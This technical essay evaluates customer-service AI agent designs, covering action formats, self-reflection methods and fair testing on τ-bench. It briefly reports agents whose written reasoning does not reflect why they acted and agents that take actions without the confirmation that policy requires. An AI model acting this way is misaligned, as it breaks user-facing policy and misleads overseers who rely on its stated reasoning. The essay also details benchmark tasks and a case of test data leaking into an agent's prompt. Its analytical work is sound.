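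Models in the same table can also be tested with different agent formats. The main ranking in τ-bench uses native function calling for every model except Llama 3, which didn't support it and used text ReAct instead. Part of the gap between Llama 3 and the other models may therefore come from the format.

### Failures that belong to this scaffold

When an agent writes its actions as plain text, the most common problem is malformed actions. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, never produced a syntactically correct action in Verma and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, even after they added more specific instructions. Parsers can also cause errors. A ReAct parser from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, reads only the last line of the output and treats the first closing square bracket as the end of the argument, so it would cut off any call that contains a list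 of item IDs.

When Yao's parser finds no action in the model's output, the program keeps the first line as the thought and asks the model again for only the action. This is safe even in a shopping environment, because no action has run yet. Sending the error back to the model as an observation also works.

The text format also seems to make the content of calls worse. In τ-bench, GPT-3.5 made 6.34 calls with a nonexistent ID per retail task when it wrote its actions as text, about three times as many as with native function calling. Neither agent wrote thoughts, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the format.

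Yao and colleagues suspected that ReAct's repeated steps on HotpotQA came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A step limit ends such a loop, but only after the agent has used up its steps. A better scaffold compares each call with the earlier ones, answers a second identical lookup with a note that nothing has changed, and refuses an identical write.

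An agent's action doesn't always follow from its thought. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct took an invalid action right after 40% of its thoughts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo after 80%. Some of those actions may have faithfully followed a wrong thought. Still, a sensible plan in the log is little assurance that the next call will match it. For example, an agent could write that Mei must choose and then call the return tool anyway.

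The hardest failure to catch is acting before asking the user. In the original ReAct tasks, the agent had everything it needed at the start and no action for asking the user a question. A customer-service agent can ask at any time, but it has to recognize when it should. τ-bench may miss this failure, because an agent that returns the right item without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still get full marks.

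In *Clarify Before Executing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied incomplete requests in software that makes 3D models, where users ask for things like "reconstruct this object" and forget to attach the picture. They argue that general frameworks such as ReAct have no mechanism for detecting what is missing from requests in this field. In their system, CLARE, a component separate from the acting agent reads the conversation before any tool runs and chooses between "execute" and "clarify".

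The researchers trained this component on simulated conversations with a user who reveals details only when asked. They scored each conversation on how well the final result matched what the user wanted, minus a penalty for every turn. Without the penalty, an agent that asked about everything would look perfect. On a benchmark of 620 vague, incomplete or mistaken requests, CLARE completed 60.4% of the single-step tasks and 43.3% of the multi-step ones, more than twice the rates of existing systems.

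Those rates are for the whole CLARE system, which also has components for summarising the conversation and writing code, but the idea is easy to use in other agents. A "clarify" action lets an agent ask questions, but something still has to decide when it should. In a shop, a fixed rule can make some of these decisions. If a customer has made two requests that involve the same order, the scaffold can block all writes until the customer has answered a question about both.

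### What a written thought is worth

Written thoughts make an agent easier to debug. In Mei's failed conversation, a thought before the return would have shown whether the model had overlooked the one-action limit or had noticed it and gone ahead. A person can also change what the agent does next by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld run that was going to fail, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task.

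An agent's written thoughts may not be a true account of why it acted. In Verma and colleagues' tests, the GPT models did about as well when their examples contained stock phrases as when they contained real reasoning, which suggests that much of what drove their actions lay outside the thoughts. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the stock phrases, so the influence of the thoughts probably varies between models. These tests measured success, not whether a particular thought led to a particular action.

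A developer can test directly whether a text agent's written reasoning affects its next action. For example, if the agent wrote that Mei must choose, the developer can run the next step twenty times with that sentence and twenty times without it. If the agent asks her equally often either way, the sentence wasn't what made it ask. This test doesn't work with the encrypted reasoning of current Claude models.

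A thought is therefore a poor basis for approving a write action. Before allowing a refund, for example, a reviewer or program should check the call itself, the order and what the customer has agreed to, rather than rely on whether the reasoning above the call sounds right.

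## Adding self-reflection

Self-reflection adds a model call after a failed attempt, after a failed step, before a tool call runs, or between drafting an answer and sending it. In each case, the agent needs a reliable sign that something is wrong and a second chance to get it right. Experiments that simply give the agent either of these can make self-reflection look much more effective than it would be in a shop.

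### Retry reflection

Reflexion repeats whole attempts at a task. When the evaluator scores an attempt as a failure, the program gives the model that score, the record of the attempt and any earlier lessons, and prompts it to write a new lesson. The program then resets the environment for the next attempt.

Shinn and colleagues give an example from the household game in which the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, and then went to desk 2, where its commands to use the lamp failed. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The advice about the order of steps made no difference, and the lamp's location helped only because the program had put everything back in the same place.

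The evaluator varied with the task. In the household game, it used a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, a GPT-3 agent solved 130 of 134 games over 12 attempts, while an agent that restarted without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the evaluator ran them.

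The programming experiments show how much depends on the evaluator. These are GPT-4's results on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| With tests, no written lessons | 60% |
| With written lessons, no tests | 52% |
| With both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke correct code. The eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a larger comparison supports this explanation. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of such programs were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, three points below GPT-4 alone.

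Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts at 100 customer requests, because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful.

### Reflecting after an error

An agent can also reflect in the middle of a run. When a step fails, a model call diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan, and the agent continues from the current state. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses this method in agents that control household devices. An evaluator scores the run after every action, and a score of zero triggers a written plan. The agent keeps the last three plans in memory. The paper calls this method Reflexion too, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether an agent starts over.

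Here the failure signal often comes for free, as an error message from a tool. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns. About one in seven, 24,510, were errors. The researchers sorted these into eight families and matched each with a way to recover:

| Error | Share | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry a limited number of times, then switch to another endpoint |
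| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Refresh credentials, ask for authorisation or escalate |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether anything changed, then retry or narrow the request |
| Resource missing | 10.5% | Verify the ID, or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the argument before retrying |
| General execution failure | 8.3% | Read the output and choose a specific remedy |
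| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, combine requests or use another permitted provider |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat as temporary unless it keeps happening |

An error can fit more than one family, so the shares are percentages of all matches. Just over half of the matches are unavailable servers, timeouts, rate limits and lost connections. Ordinary code can handle most of these, as long as it checks whether a write went through before repeating it. A model's diagnosis is more useful for a missing resource or an invalid argument, where the agent's own call is often the problem.

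In Mei Davis's conversation, the failed exchange returned such an error. The agent could no longer carry out the exchange, but it could have worked out the cause instead of guessing at "a status issue". It could also have told her what each option was worth. Even then, stating those two sums would have made the run pass, because the shop's database was already in the right state.

This design gets no signal to react to when a wrong call succeeds. For example, the agent that exchanged a lamp for the wrong model received a normal confirmation.

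### Checking a call before it runs

Mishra and colleagues built a check for τ-bench that holds back each proposed tool call while two models review it. The "retriever" uses all the customer's messages so far to find the policy rules that apply, and the "verifier" checks the call against those rules. The verifier's justification then goes back to the agent. The loop runs only once, so the verifier doesn't check the agent's response to it.

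Mei asked for both a return and an exchange, so a good retriever would pick the rules on both. The verifier would still approve her return, which breaks no rule on its own, unless its prompt also included a check for whether the call would prevent anything else the customer wants.

The verifier that Mishra and colleagues describe receives the rules and the planned call but not the order record, so it can't check whether the order has been delivered or whether an item ID belongs to the bottle or the chair. A builder should either include the record or leave those checks to code.

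The check also runs on tool calls where it does little good. Mei's conversation had seven tool calls, only two of them writes, and running the retriever and verifier on all seven would add 14 model calls. Checking only writes would cut that to four. But the check doesn't cover messages to the customer, so it can't catch a wrong price or a missing total.

The failure signal here is only another model's opinion, so the agent may drop a correct call if the verifier objects to it. On τ-bench, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate overall with this check than with plain function calling.

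### Revising the answer

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it over several rounds. It was designed for single pieces of text, without tools. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) tested a one-round version for agents. After the agent finishes, a model call reads the whole record and the answer, marks the answer correct or incorrect, and rewrites it if necessary. The call uses only evidence already in the record and makes no new tool calls, which keeps the added computation small but means it can't find a fact that the agent never looked up.

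A customer-service agent could do the same with each message before sending it. A reviser given Mei's script of requests might detect that a reply included the savings on the exchanges but not the $54.04 refund.

### When the agent has one chance

Yao and colleagues raised their one-chance objection against Reflexion, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop. It applies very unevenly to the four designs:

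| Design | Sign of failure | Second chance | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry reflection | A score for the whole attempt | Resetting the environment | Yes |
| Reflection after an error | An error message or a score for the step | The rest of the run | Only if the failed step changed something |
| Pre-execution check | A model's judgement of the call | The call hasn't run yet | No |
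| Answer revision | A model's judgement of the text | Nobody has read the text yet | No, but it can't undo earlier writes |

The pre-execution check and answer revision avoid the objection because they act before anything has happened. Their signal is weaker, though, because the model has to predict the failure rather than observe it.

Retry reflection still suits work that a program can reset, such as writing code against tests or answering questions from read-only sources. A shop could also use it before launch, on simulated customers. Its staff could then read the lessons and add those that would help other customers, such as "Ask whether the customer wants anything else changed before returning an item", to the agent's standing instructions. They would leave out details that matter to only one customer, such as the price of Mei's pet bed.

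### What retries cost

Simhadri measured the cost of these additions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each method with three random seeds. The tasks were HotpotQA, FEVER and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems for which the agent had a calculator. The baseline was text ReAct. Majority voting ran the agent three times and took the most common answer.

Tokens per correct answer are the average tokens per question divided by the accuracy. On HotpotQA, Reflexion used 46,567 tokens per question and got 46.0% right, so each correct answer cost about 101,000 tokens. The last column divides a method's additional tokens over ReAct by its gain in accuracy, which gives the price of each additional correct answer:

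| Task and method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: ReAct | 38.3% | 9,162 | 24,000 | |
| HotpotQA: answer revision | 39.2% | 12,399 | 31,700 | gain too small |
| HotpotQA: majority voting | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63,100 | 306,000 |
| HotpotQA: Reflexion | 46.0% | 46,567 | 101,300 | 486,000 |
| FEVER: ReAct | 62.2% | 3,508 | 5,700 | |
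| FEVER: answer revision | 63.7% | 5,996 | 9,500 | gain too small |
| FEVER: majority voting | 63.3% | 10,752 | 17,100 | gain too small |
| FEVER: Reflexion | 78.4% | 18,715 | 24,000 | 94,000 |
| GSM8K: ReAct | 75.7% | 3,720 | 4,900 | |
| GSM8K: answer revision | 85.9% | 4,752 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| GSM8K: majority voting | 79.2% | 11,434 | 14,400 | 220,000 |
| GSM8K: Reflexion | 84.7% | 5,676 | 6,700 | 22,000 |

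On both Wikipedia tasks, a correct answer from Reflexion cost 4.2 times as much as one from ReAct. On HotpotQA, Reflexion scored 7.7 points higher than ReAct but used 5.08 times as many tokens per question.

Even these figures make Reflexion look better than it would in deployment. After each attempt, Simhadri's program compared the answer with the reference answer and stopped if it was right, allowing up to seven attempts. A deployed agent couldn't be checked this way, because the reference answer wouldn't be available. The check protected every correct answer from further changes and saved the tokens that further attempts would have used. Each retry also showed the agent that its previous answer was wrong, so on FEVER, which has only three possible verdicts, it could find the right one by elimination. Simhadri acknowledges that a deployed version would be less accurate and cost more, but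 did not measure by how much.

Majority voting is the fairer comparison because it doesn't need a reference answer. On HotpotQA it came within 1.6 points of Reflexion with 40% fewer tokens. The token counts contradict Simhadri's description of the sampling methods as even more expensive than Reflexion on this task. FEVER is the better case for retries, since voting gained almost nothing there, but it is also the task where knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the most about the correct one.

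Many retries used a lot of tokens without correcting the answer. In one seed, Simhadri examined the quarter of FEVER questions on which Reflexion had used the most tokens. Reflexion got 97 of these 125 questions wrong, and in 84 of the 97 it kept giving the same answer. A scaffold could save many of these tokens by stopping when a retry repeats the previous answer.

The study tested one model, with its thinking mode switched off, on tasks where searching does not change the environment. In a shop, a retry would also repeat any actions that change data.

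### Criticism without outside feedback

Simhadri's use of reference answers repeats a problem that researchers had identified three years earlier. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that the gains in earlier studies of self-correction, including Reflexion, depended on the reference answer deciding when to stop. They ran the same procedure with and without it. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

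| Model and task | First answer | Reference answer stops the loop | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score fell without the reference answer. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA was too large to be chance, but GPT-4's two-point drop there could be, because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions per task. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look plausible, and a request to review the answer can push the model towards one of them. The researchers tried three wordings of the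 request with GPT-4 Turbo, and none raised its score above that of its first answers.

Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier experiments. The first was that the methods being compared used different amounts of computation. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, a debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second flaw was a weak initial prompt. In a constrained writing task, Self-Refine reported a gain from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the detailed requirements from the feedback prompt into the initial prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

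Researchers kept arguing about the conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts it in its title, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in models' self-correction.

Simhadri more recently tested answer revision without outside feedback, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.2 points, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had lost accuracy in 2023. Simhadri attributes the gain to the type of task, since mistakes in these problems are slips in calculation or reasoning that a reviser can correct without new evidence. But that was equally true in 2023, so it doesn't explain why the results differ. The starting score of 75.7% is also suspiciously low, given that GPT-4 had answered 95.5% of its sample correctly in 2023 with an ordinary prompt. The ReAct agent had 16 times as many failed model calls per question on GSM8K as on HotpotQA. Part of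 the gain may therefore come from correcting errors caused by the text format, much as Self-Refine had made up for a weak first prompt.

On the two Wikipedia tasks, revision raised scores by 0.9 and 1.5 points, less than the variation between seeds. Most of the agents' errors there were bad searches or stopping too early, and an agent can't find a missing page by rereading the same record.

The 2023 finding is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a model that rereads its own reasoning with no new information to check it against. A shop's agent has order records, error messages and a written policy, all of which come from outside the model. Comparing a planned refund with the order is much easier than judging an answer by rereading the reasoning behind it. Builders should give the reflecting model outside information to check against and, where the task allows, compare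 the result with running the agent several times for the same money.

### Training models to reflect

Prompting a model to reflect can't help much if the model doesn't understand why it failed. Dong and colleagues argue that this limits Reflexion, because when a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, so the model's criticism tends to repeat that plan. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to reflect. *Re-ReST* (2024) trained a separate reflector model, used it to produce additional training examples, and trained the agent on those together with its own attempts.

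Agent-Reflex trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The training has three stages:

1. **Collecting recovery rules.** The researchers built 557 simulated services, modelled on popular real ones, and replaced a fifth of tool returns with errors from the eight families. Nine models attempted the tasks. An analyser model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 rules for recovering.
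2. **Learning from repaired runs.** The program returns a failed run to the moment before the first mistake, shows Qwen3-8B the relevant rule and lets it continue. If it completes the task, the run becomes a training example with the rule deleted, so the model learns to recover without the hint. In other examples the model restarts from the beginning, or a simulated user corrects it. Some of the user's corrections are deliberately wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to obey every one. The final set had 54,000 runs.
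3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on 2,500 tasks, with errors injected into a quarter of its attempts. The training rewards success. It also reinforces the choices that the model itself would have found more likely with the recovery rule in its prompt.

The table gives scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also act on the shared system, and the average over five tool-use benchmarks:

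| Model | τ²-bench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no additions | 26.2 | 40.2 |
| With Reflexion prompting | 34.5 | 44.7 |
| Agent-R, trained on corrected runs | 30.6 | 40.1 |
| NoisyAgent, trained with injected noise | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| EnvScaler, trained in many simulated services | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| Agent-World, trained in many simulated services | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 58.6 |
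| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 80.0 | 64.4 |

Agent-Reflex has the best average of the small models, although Dong and colleagues had to reproduce Agent-R, NoisyAgent and Agent-World themselves. But on the retail tasks, which are the most like Mei's, Agent-World scored 72.8 and Agent-Reflex 68.4. Most of Agent-Reflex's lead on τ²-bench comes from the telecom tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reflection. EnvScaler used the same pool of reinforcement-learning tasks, but Agent-Reflex also had 54,000 additional runs, many of them ordinary successes. On τ²-bench tasks with injected noise, the model scored 45.9, compared with 20.2 for plain Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the examples that resumed from a mistake lowered the score by 4.6 points, more than leaving out any other component. The researchers didn't test a version without any of the reflective examples, which would have shown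 how much those examples contributed.

In those noisy tests, though, the injected errors threw Agent-Reflex off course less often than plain Qwen3-8B (28.5% of runs versus 56.1%). Reflexion prompting hardly helped under the same noise.

Trained reflection adds no extra model calls when the agent runs, so the customer doesn't wait for a critic. But the recovery rules came from a fixed snapshot of the services, and they don't update when a tool's interface changes. A company that uses a hosted model can't train it this way, but it can write similar recovery rules into its tool descriptions and error messages and edit them when a tool changes.

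## Setting up a fair test

Reflexion and Self-Refine each owed part of a reported gain to unequal conditions: access to the answer key in one case and a weak baseline prompt in the other. A fair test gives every design the same information and the same chances. For a customer-service agent, it has four steps:

1. Fix the model and its settings, the tool definitions, the policy text and the simulated customer.
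2. Change one design choice at a time: the action format, the written reasoning or the feedback step.
3. Run every task several times with each design.
4. Score each run by the final state of the environment.

### Holding everything else still

A fair test keeps the model's exact version and reasoning effort the same throughout. The tools should also stay the same, since Wu and colleagues gained 14 points on retail with a set of changes focused on the tools.

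The simulated customer is also a language model, and studies choose different ones. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study that audits τ-bench and proposes a safeguard for agents, used Claude Sonnet 4. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable, even for the same agent on the same task. The limit on turns also affects scores. *SABER* ended every conversation after 30 turns, and an agent that pauses to ask for confirmation gets less done within that limit.

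Four agents are enough to separate the three design choices:

| Agent | Action format | Reasoning before actions | Feedback step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | native calls | off | none |
| B | native calls | on | none |
| C | plain text | on | none |
| D | native calls | on | check before each write |

The gap between A and B measures the effect of reasoning, the gap between B and C measures the effect of the format, and the gap between B and D measures the effect of the check. A and C differ in both reasoning and format, so comparing them would not separate the two effects.

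D also makes more model calls than B, so if D wins, the test may only show that spending more money helps. Rerunning the comparison with B at a higher reasoning effort, so that both cost about the same per task, would help rule this out.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench takes care of most of this procedure. It has 115 retail tasks, including Mei Davis's return, and 50 airline tasks. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent never sees either database directly. It sees only what the lookup tools return, and it can change the data only through write tools, of which the shop has seven and the airline six.

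Each task has a script for the customer and an answer key listing the correct actions. A run starts with a fresh copy of the database. The simulator plays the customer from the script, and the agent talks to it and calls tools until the conversation ends. The program then compares the database with the state that the answer key's actions would produce, and checks the agent's messages for any required facts. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

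This scoring doesn't need a judge to read the conversation, and it accepts any route to the right state, so extra lookups aren't penalized. But it works only if there is exactly one right state, so the customer's script has to settle every choice in advance. Mei's script says which she prefers if the shop can do only one of the two things she wants. Without that line, the return and the exchange would both be defensible, but the answer key would mark one of them wrong.

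Some rules, such as asking for confirmation, leave no trace in the database, so a builder who cares about them also needs a measure taken from the conversation.

### The successors

Sierra, the company whose researchers created τ-bench, has released two successors. The first, τ²-bench (June 2025), adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, 15 that read the state of a mock phone and 15 that change it. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair ("Could you check whether airplane mode is on?"). Barres and colleagues built 2,285 telecom tasks by combining small faults and picked 114 for the benchmark. A telecom run passes if the final state meets certain conditions, such as the phone having service, so a task can have more than one acceptable ending.

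The telecom domain also has a "no-user" mode, in which the agent gets a written ticket and all of the customer's tools and must fix the phone alone. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower when it had to work through a customer instead, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. A builder can run the same comparison to find out whether a scaffold fails at reasoning or at conversation, which need different fixes.

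Sierra released the second successor, τ³-bench, in March 2026. According to Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, it adds spoken conversations and a banking domain whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best model Sierra tested, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. The release also corrects many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a page for running the benchmark, lists 375 tasks across the four domains. A new test should start from these corrected tasks.

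### Repeating every task: pass^k

One run per task is weak evidence of how an agent will handle the same kind of request every day. Even at a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), small numerical effects on the provider's servers can make repeated runs differ. The simulated customer's wording can also vary.

Repeating the tasks is affordable. Barres and colleagues paid about 14.5 cents per conversation with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. At that price, running four designs five times each on all 115 retail tasks would cost about $330.

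Suppose that c of a task's n runs succeeded. If someone picked k of those runs at random, the chance that all k were successes would be C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the average of this fraction over all tasks. Here it is for three tasks with five runs each:

| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
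| First | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Second | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.733 | 0.567 | 0.333 |

For the second task, C(4,2)/C(5,2) is 6/10, or 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, which is slightly too high. A rate measured from five runs can be too high or too low, and squaring exaggerates the high errors more than the low ones. The combinations formula doesn't have this bias.

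The average of the tasks' success rates each raised to the fifth power is larger than the fifth power of their average, unless all tasks are equally hard. Pass^5 is therefore higher here than 0.733^5, which is 0.212. The agent succeeded at the first task every time, so that task alone contributes one third to pass^5, as it would for any number of repeats. The difference can be very large. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's function-calling agent had a pass^1 of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas 0.61^8 is only about 2%.

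Pass^k mixes accuracy with consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 0.60. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.59. A shop could send the tasks the first agent always fails to human staff, once it had identified them, but the second agent's failures could occur on any task. Reporting pass^1 beside pass^5 distinguishes the two agents, because pass^1 is 0.60 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

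With five runs per task, each task's pass^5 is either 0 or 1, so one unlucky failure reduces it to 0. Pass^3 is steadier. Pass^k is also easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 for all three tasks above when k is 5. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the run that worked, but not customer service, where each customer gets only one run.

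### Measuring consistency alone

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a way to measure consistency separately from accuracy. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p−1)². This is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The three tasks above score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.467.

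The expression comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p−1)². With few runs, though, the measure tends to score unreliable agents too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, which the researchers group into four dimensions:

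| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds and order of actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence, given after each task, matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly, according to a model that reads the record |

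The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it leaves out the flagship models of late 2026. The tasks were τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. Each model ran every task five times.

The researchers conclude that over two years accuracy improved a lot but reliability improved only a little, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. In a shop, the order can matter a great deal, as it did for Mei.

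The overall reliability score is less separate from accuracy than the paper suggests. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the predictability part compares the agent's confidence with its results. An agent that is always confident will therefore score higher on that part just by being right more often. Among the 13 agents on the project's results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, but only about 0.25 with outcome consistency.

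Outcome consistency is therefore the better evidence that accuracy and reliability differ. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time, while an agent with 65.4% accuracy has a consistency of 0.31, not far above the 0.2 expected from coin flips. Some of that inconsistency may come from the simulated customer rather than the agent, and the measure can't separate the two.

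Rabanser and colleagues used a function-calling loop for τ-bench and a ReAct-style loop for GAIA. Because the tasks differed, their results cannot show whether one scaffold is more reliable than another. The researchers acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. A builder could compare scaffolds by computing outcome consistency for agents A to D.

### Faulty answer keys

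Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 have known faults. Cuadron and colleagues describe such faults in their audit. In one airline task, the answer key requires a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. In a retail task, the key requires exchanging an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Other keys accept only one of several valid outcomes, such as a booking with no checked bags when one with three free bags would be equally correct.

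Many scripts are also too vague. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file, but the answer key accepts only one of them. Only 24 airline tasks are outside the "clean" set of 26, so at least seven of the clean tasks must have scripts that this audit judged vague.

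Such faults can reorder a ranking. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions of the airline half, using native function calling and averaging over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The faults are worse than random noise for comparing scaffolds, because they lower the scores of careful agents. An agent with a pre-execution check might well notice that the policy rules out the $150 certificate, refuse it and lose the point, while a careless agent would pass. A builder could then wrongly conclude that the check makes the agent worse.

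Dropping the faulty tasks may also make the test easier. The 13 agents in *τ-bench (airline, original)* average 44% on all 50 tasks, and the agents on the clean list average 62%. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from better answer keys and how much from easier tasks. Correcting tasks is better than deleting them, but it takes more work.

Anyone writing a new test should read every task that all designs fail, since the results alone don't show whether a task is impossible or just hard. They should also read every task on which the designs get different results. In both cases, they shouldn't know which design produced which result.

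### Customers who leave the script

Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible to complete:

| Domain | Conversations with a simulator error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, even a perfect agent would fail about one airline conversation in eight. Barres and colleagues credit the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools. A simulated customer who looks up whether airplane mode is on has less opportunity to invent an answer than one working from a written description.

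Simulator errors probably bias the results against cautious designs, rather than only adding noise, because an agent that asks more questions gives the simulator more turns in which to make mistakes. One remedy is to mark conversations with critical errors, without knowing which design they came from, and run those again.

### Unequal prompt effort

Builders tend to improve the prompt for their own design and leave the baseline's unchanged. Anthropic's airline result for the think tool has this problem, since only the version with the tool got a prompt with worked examples. The fix is to tune every design for the same amount of time, on tasks that don't appear in the final test.

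Test examples can easily end up in an agent's prompt by accident. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard once listed a τ-bench agent that had worked examples in its prompt. The team deleted the agent's results in December 2025 because some of those examples came from the test itself, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

A builder who rewrites the policy text for one agent should test all the agents again with the new text, because the change can help one design and hurt another. When Barres and colleagues rewrote the telecom policy as step-by-step workflows, scores rose slightly in the normal and no-user modes but fell when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions.

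### Is the difference real?

Suppose agent D scores three points higher than agent B. With 50 tasks, that could easily be luck. A rough 95% range for a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each from N runs, is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1−p₁)/N + p₂(1−p₂)/N )

Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard, also called SABER, that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each write. They published average scores over three runs, which makes about 150 runs for the airline tasks and 345 for retail. The formula gives these ranges for three of their results on the corrected tasks:

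| Model and tasks | Without SABER | With SABER | Difference in points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking, airline | 58.5% | 78.2% | +19.7 | +9 to +30 |
| GPT-5, airline | 78.9% | 82.0% | +3.1 | −6 to +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 82.3% | 81.0% | −1.3 | −7 to +4 |

Only Qwen3's gain is clearly real. The paper calls the improvements consistent, and SABER does better in ten of the twelve τ-bench comparisons, but for the stronger models any single comparison is weak evidence of a gain.

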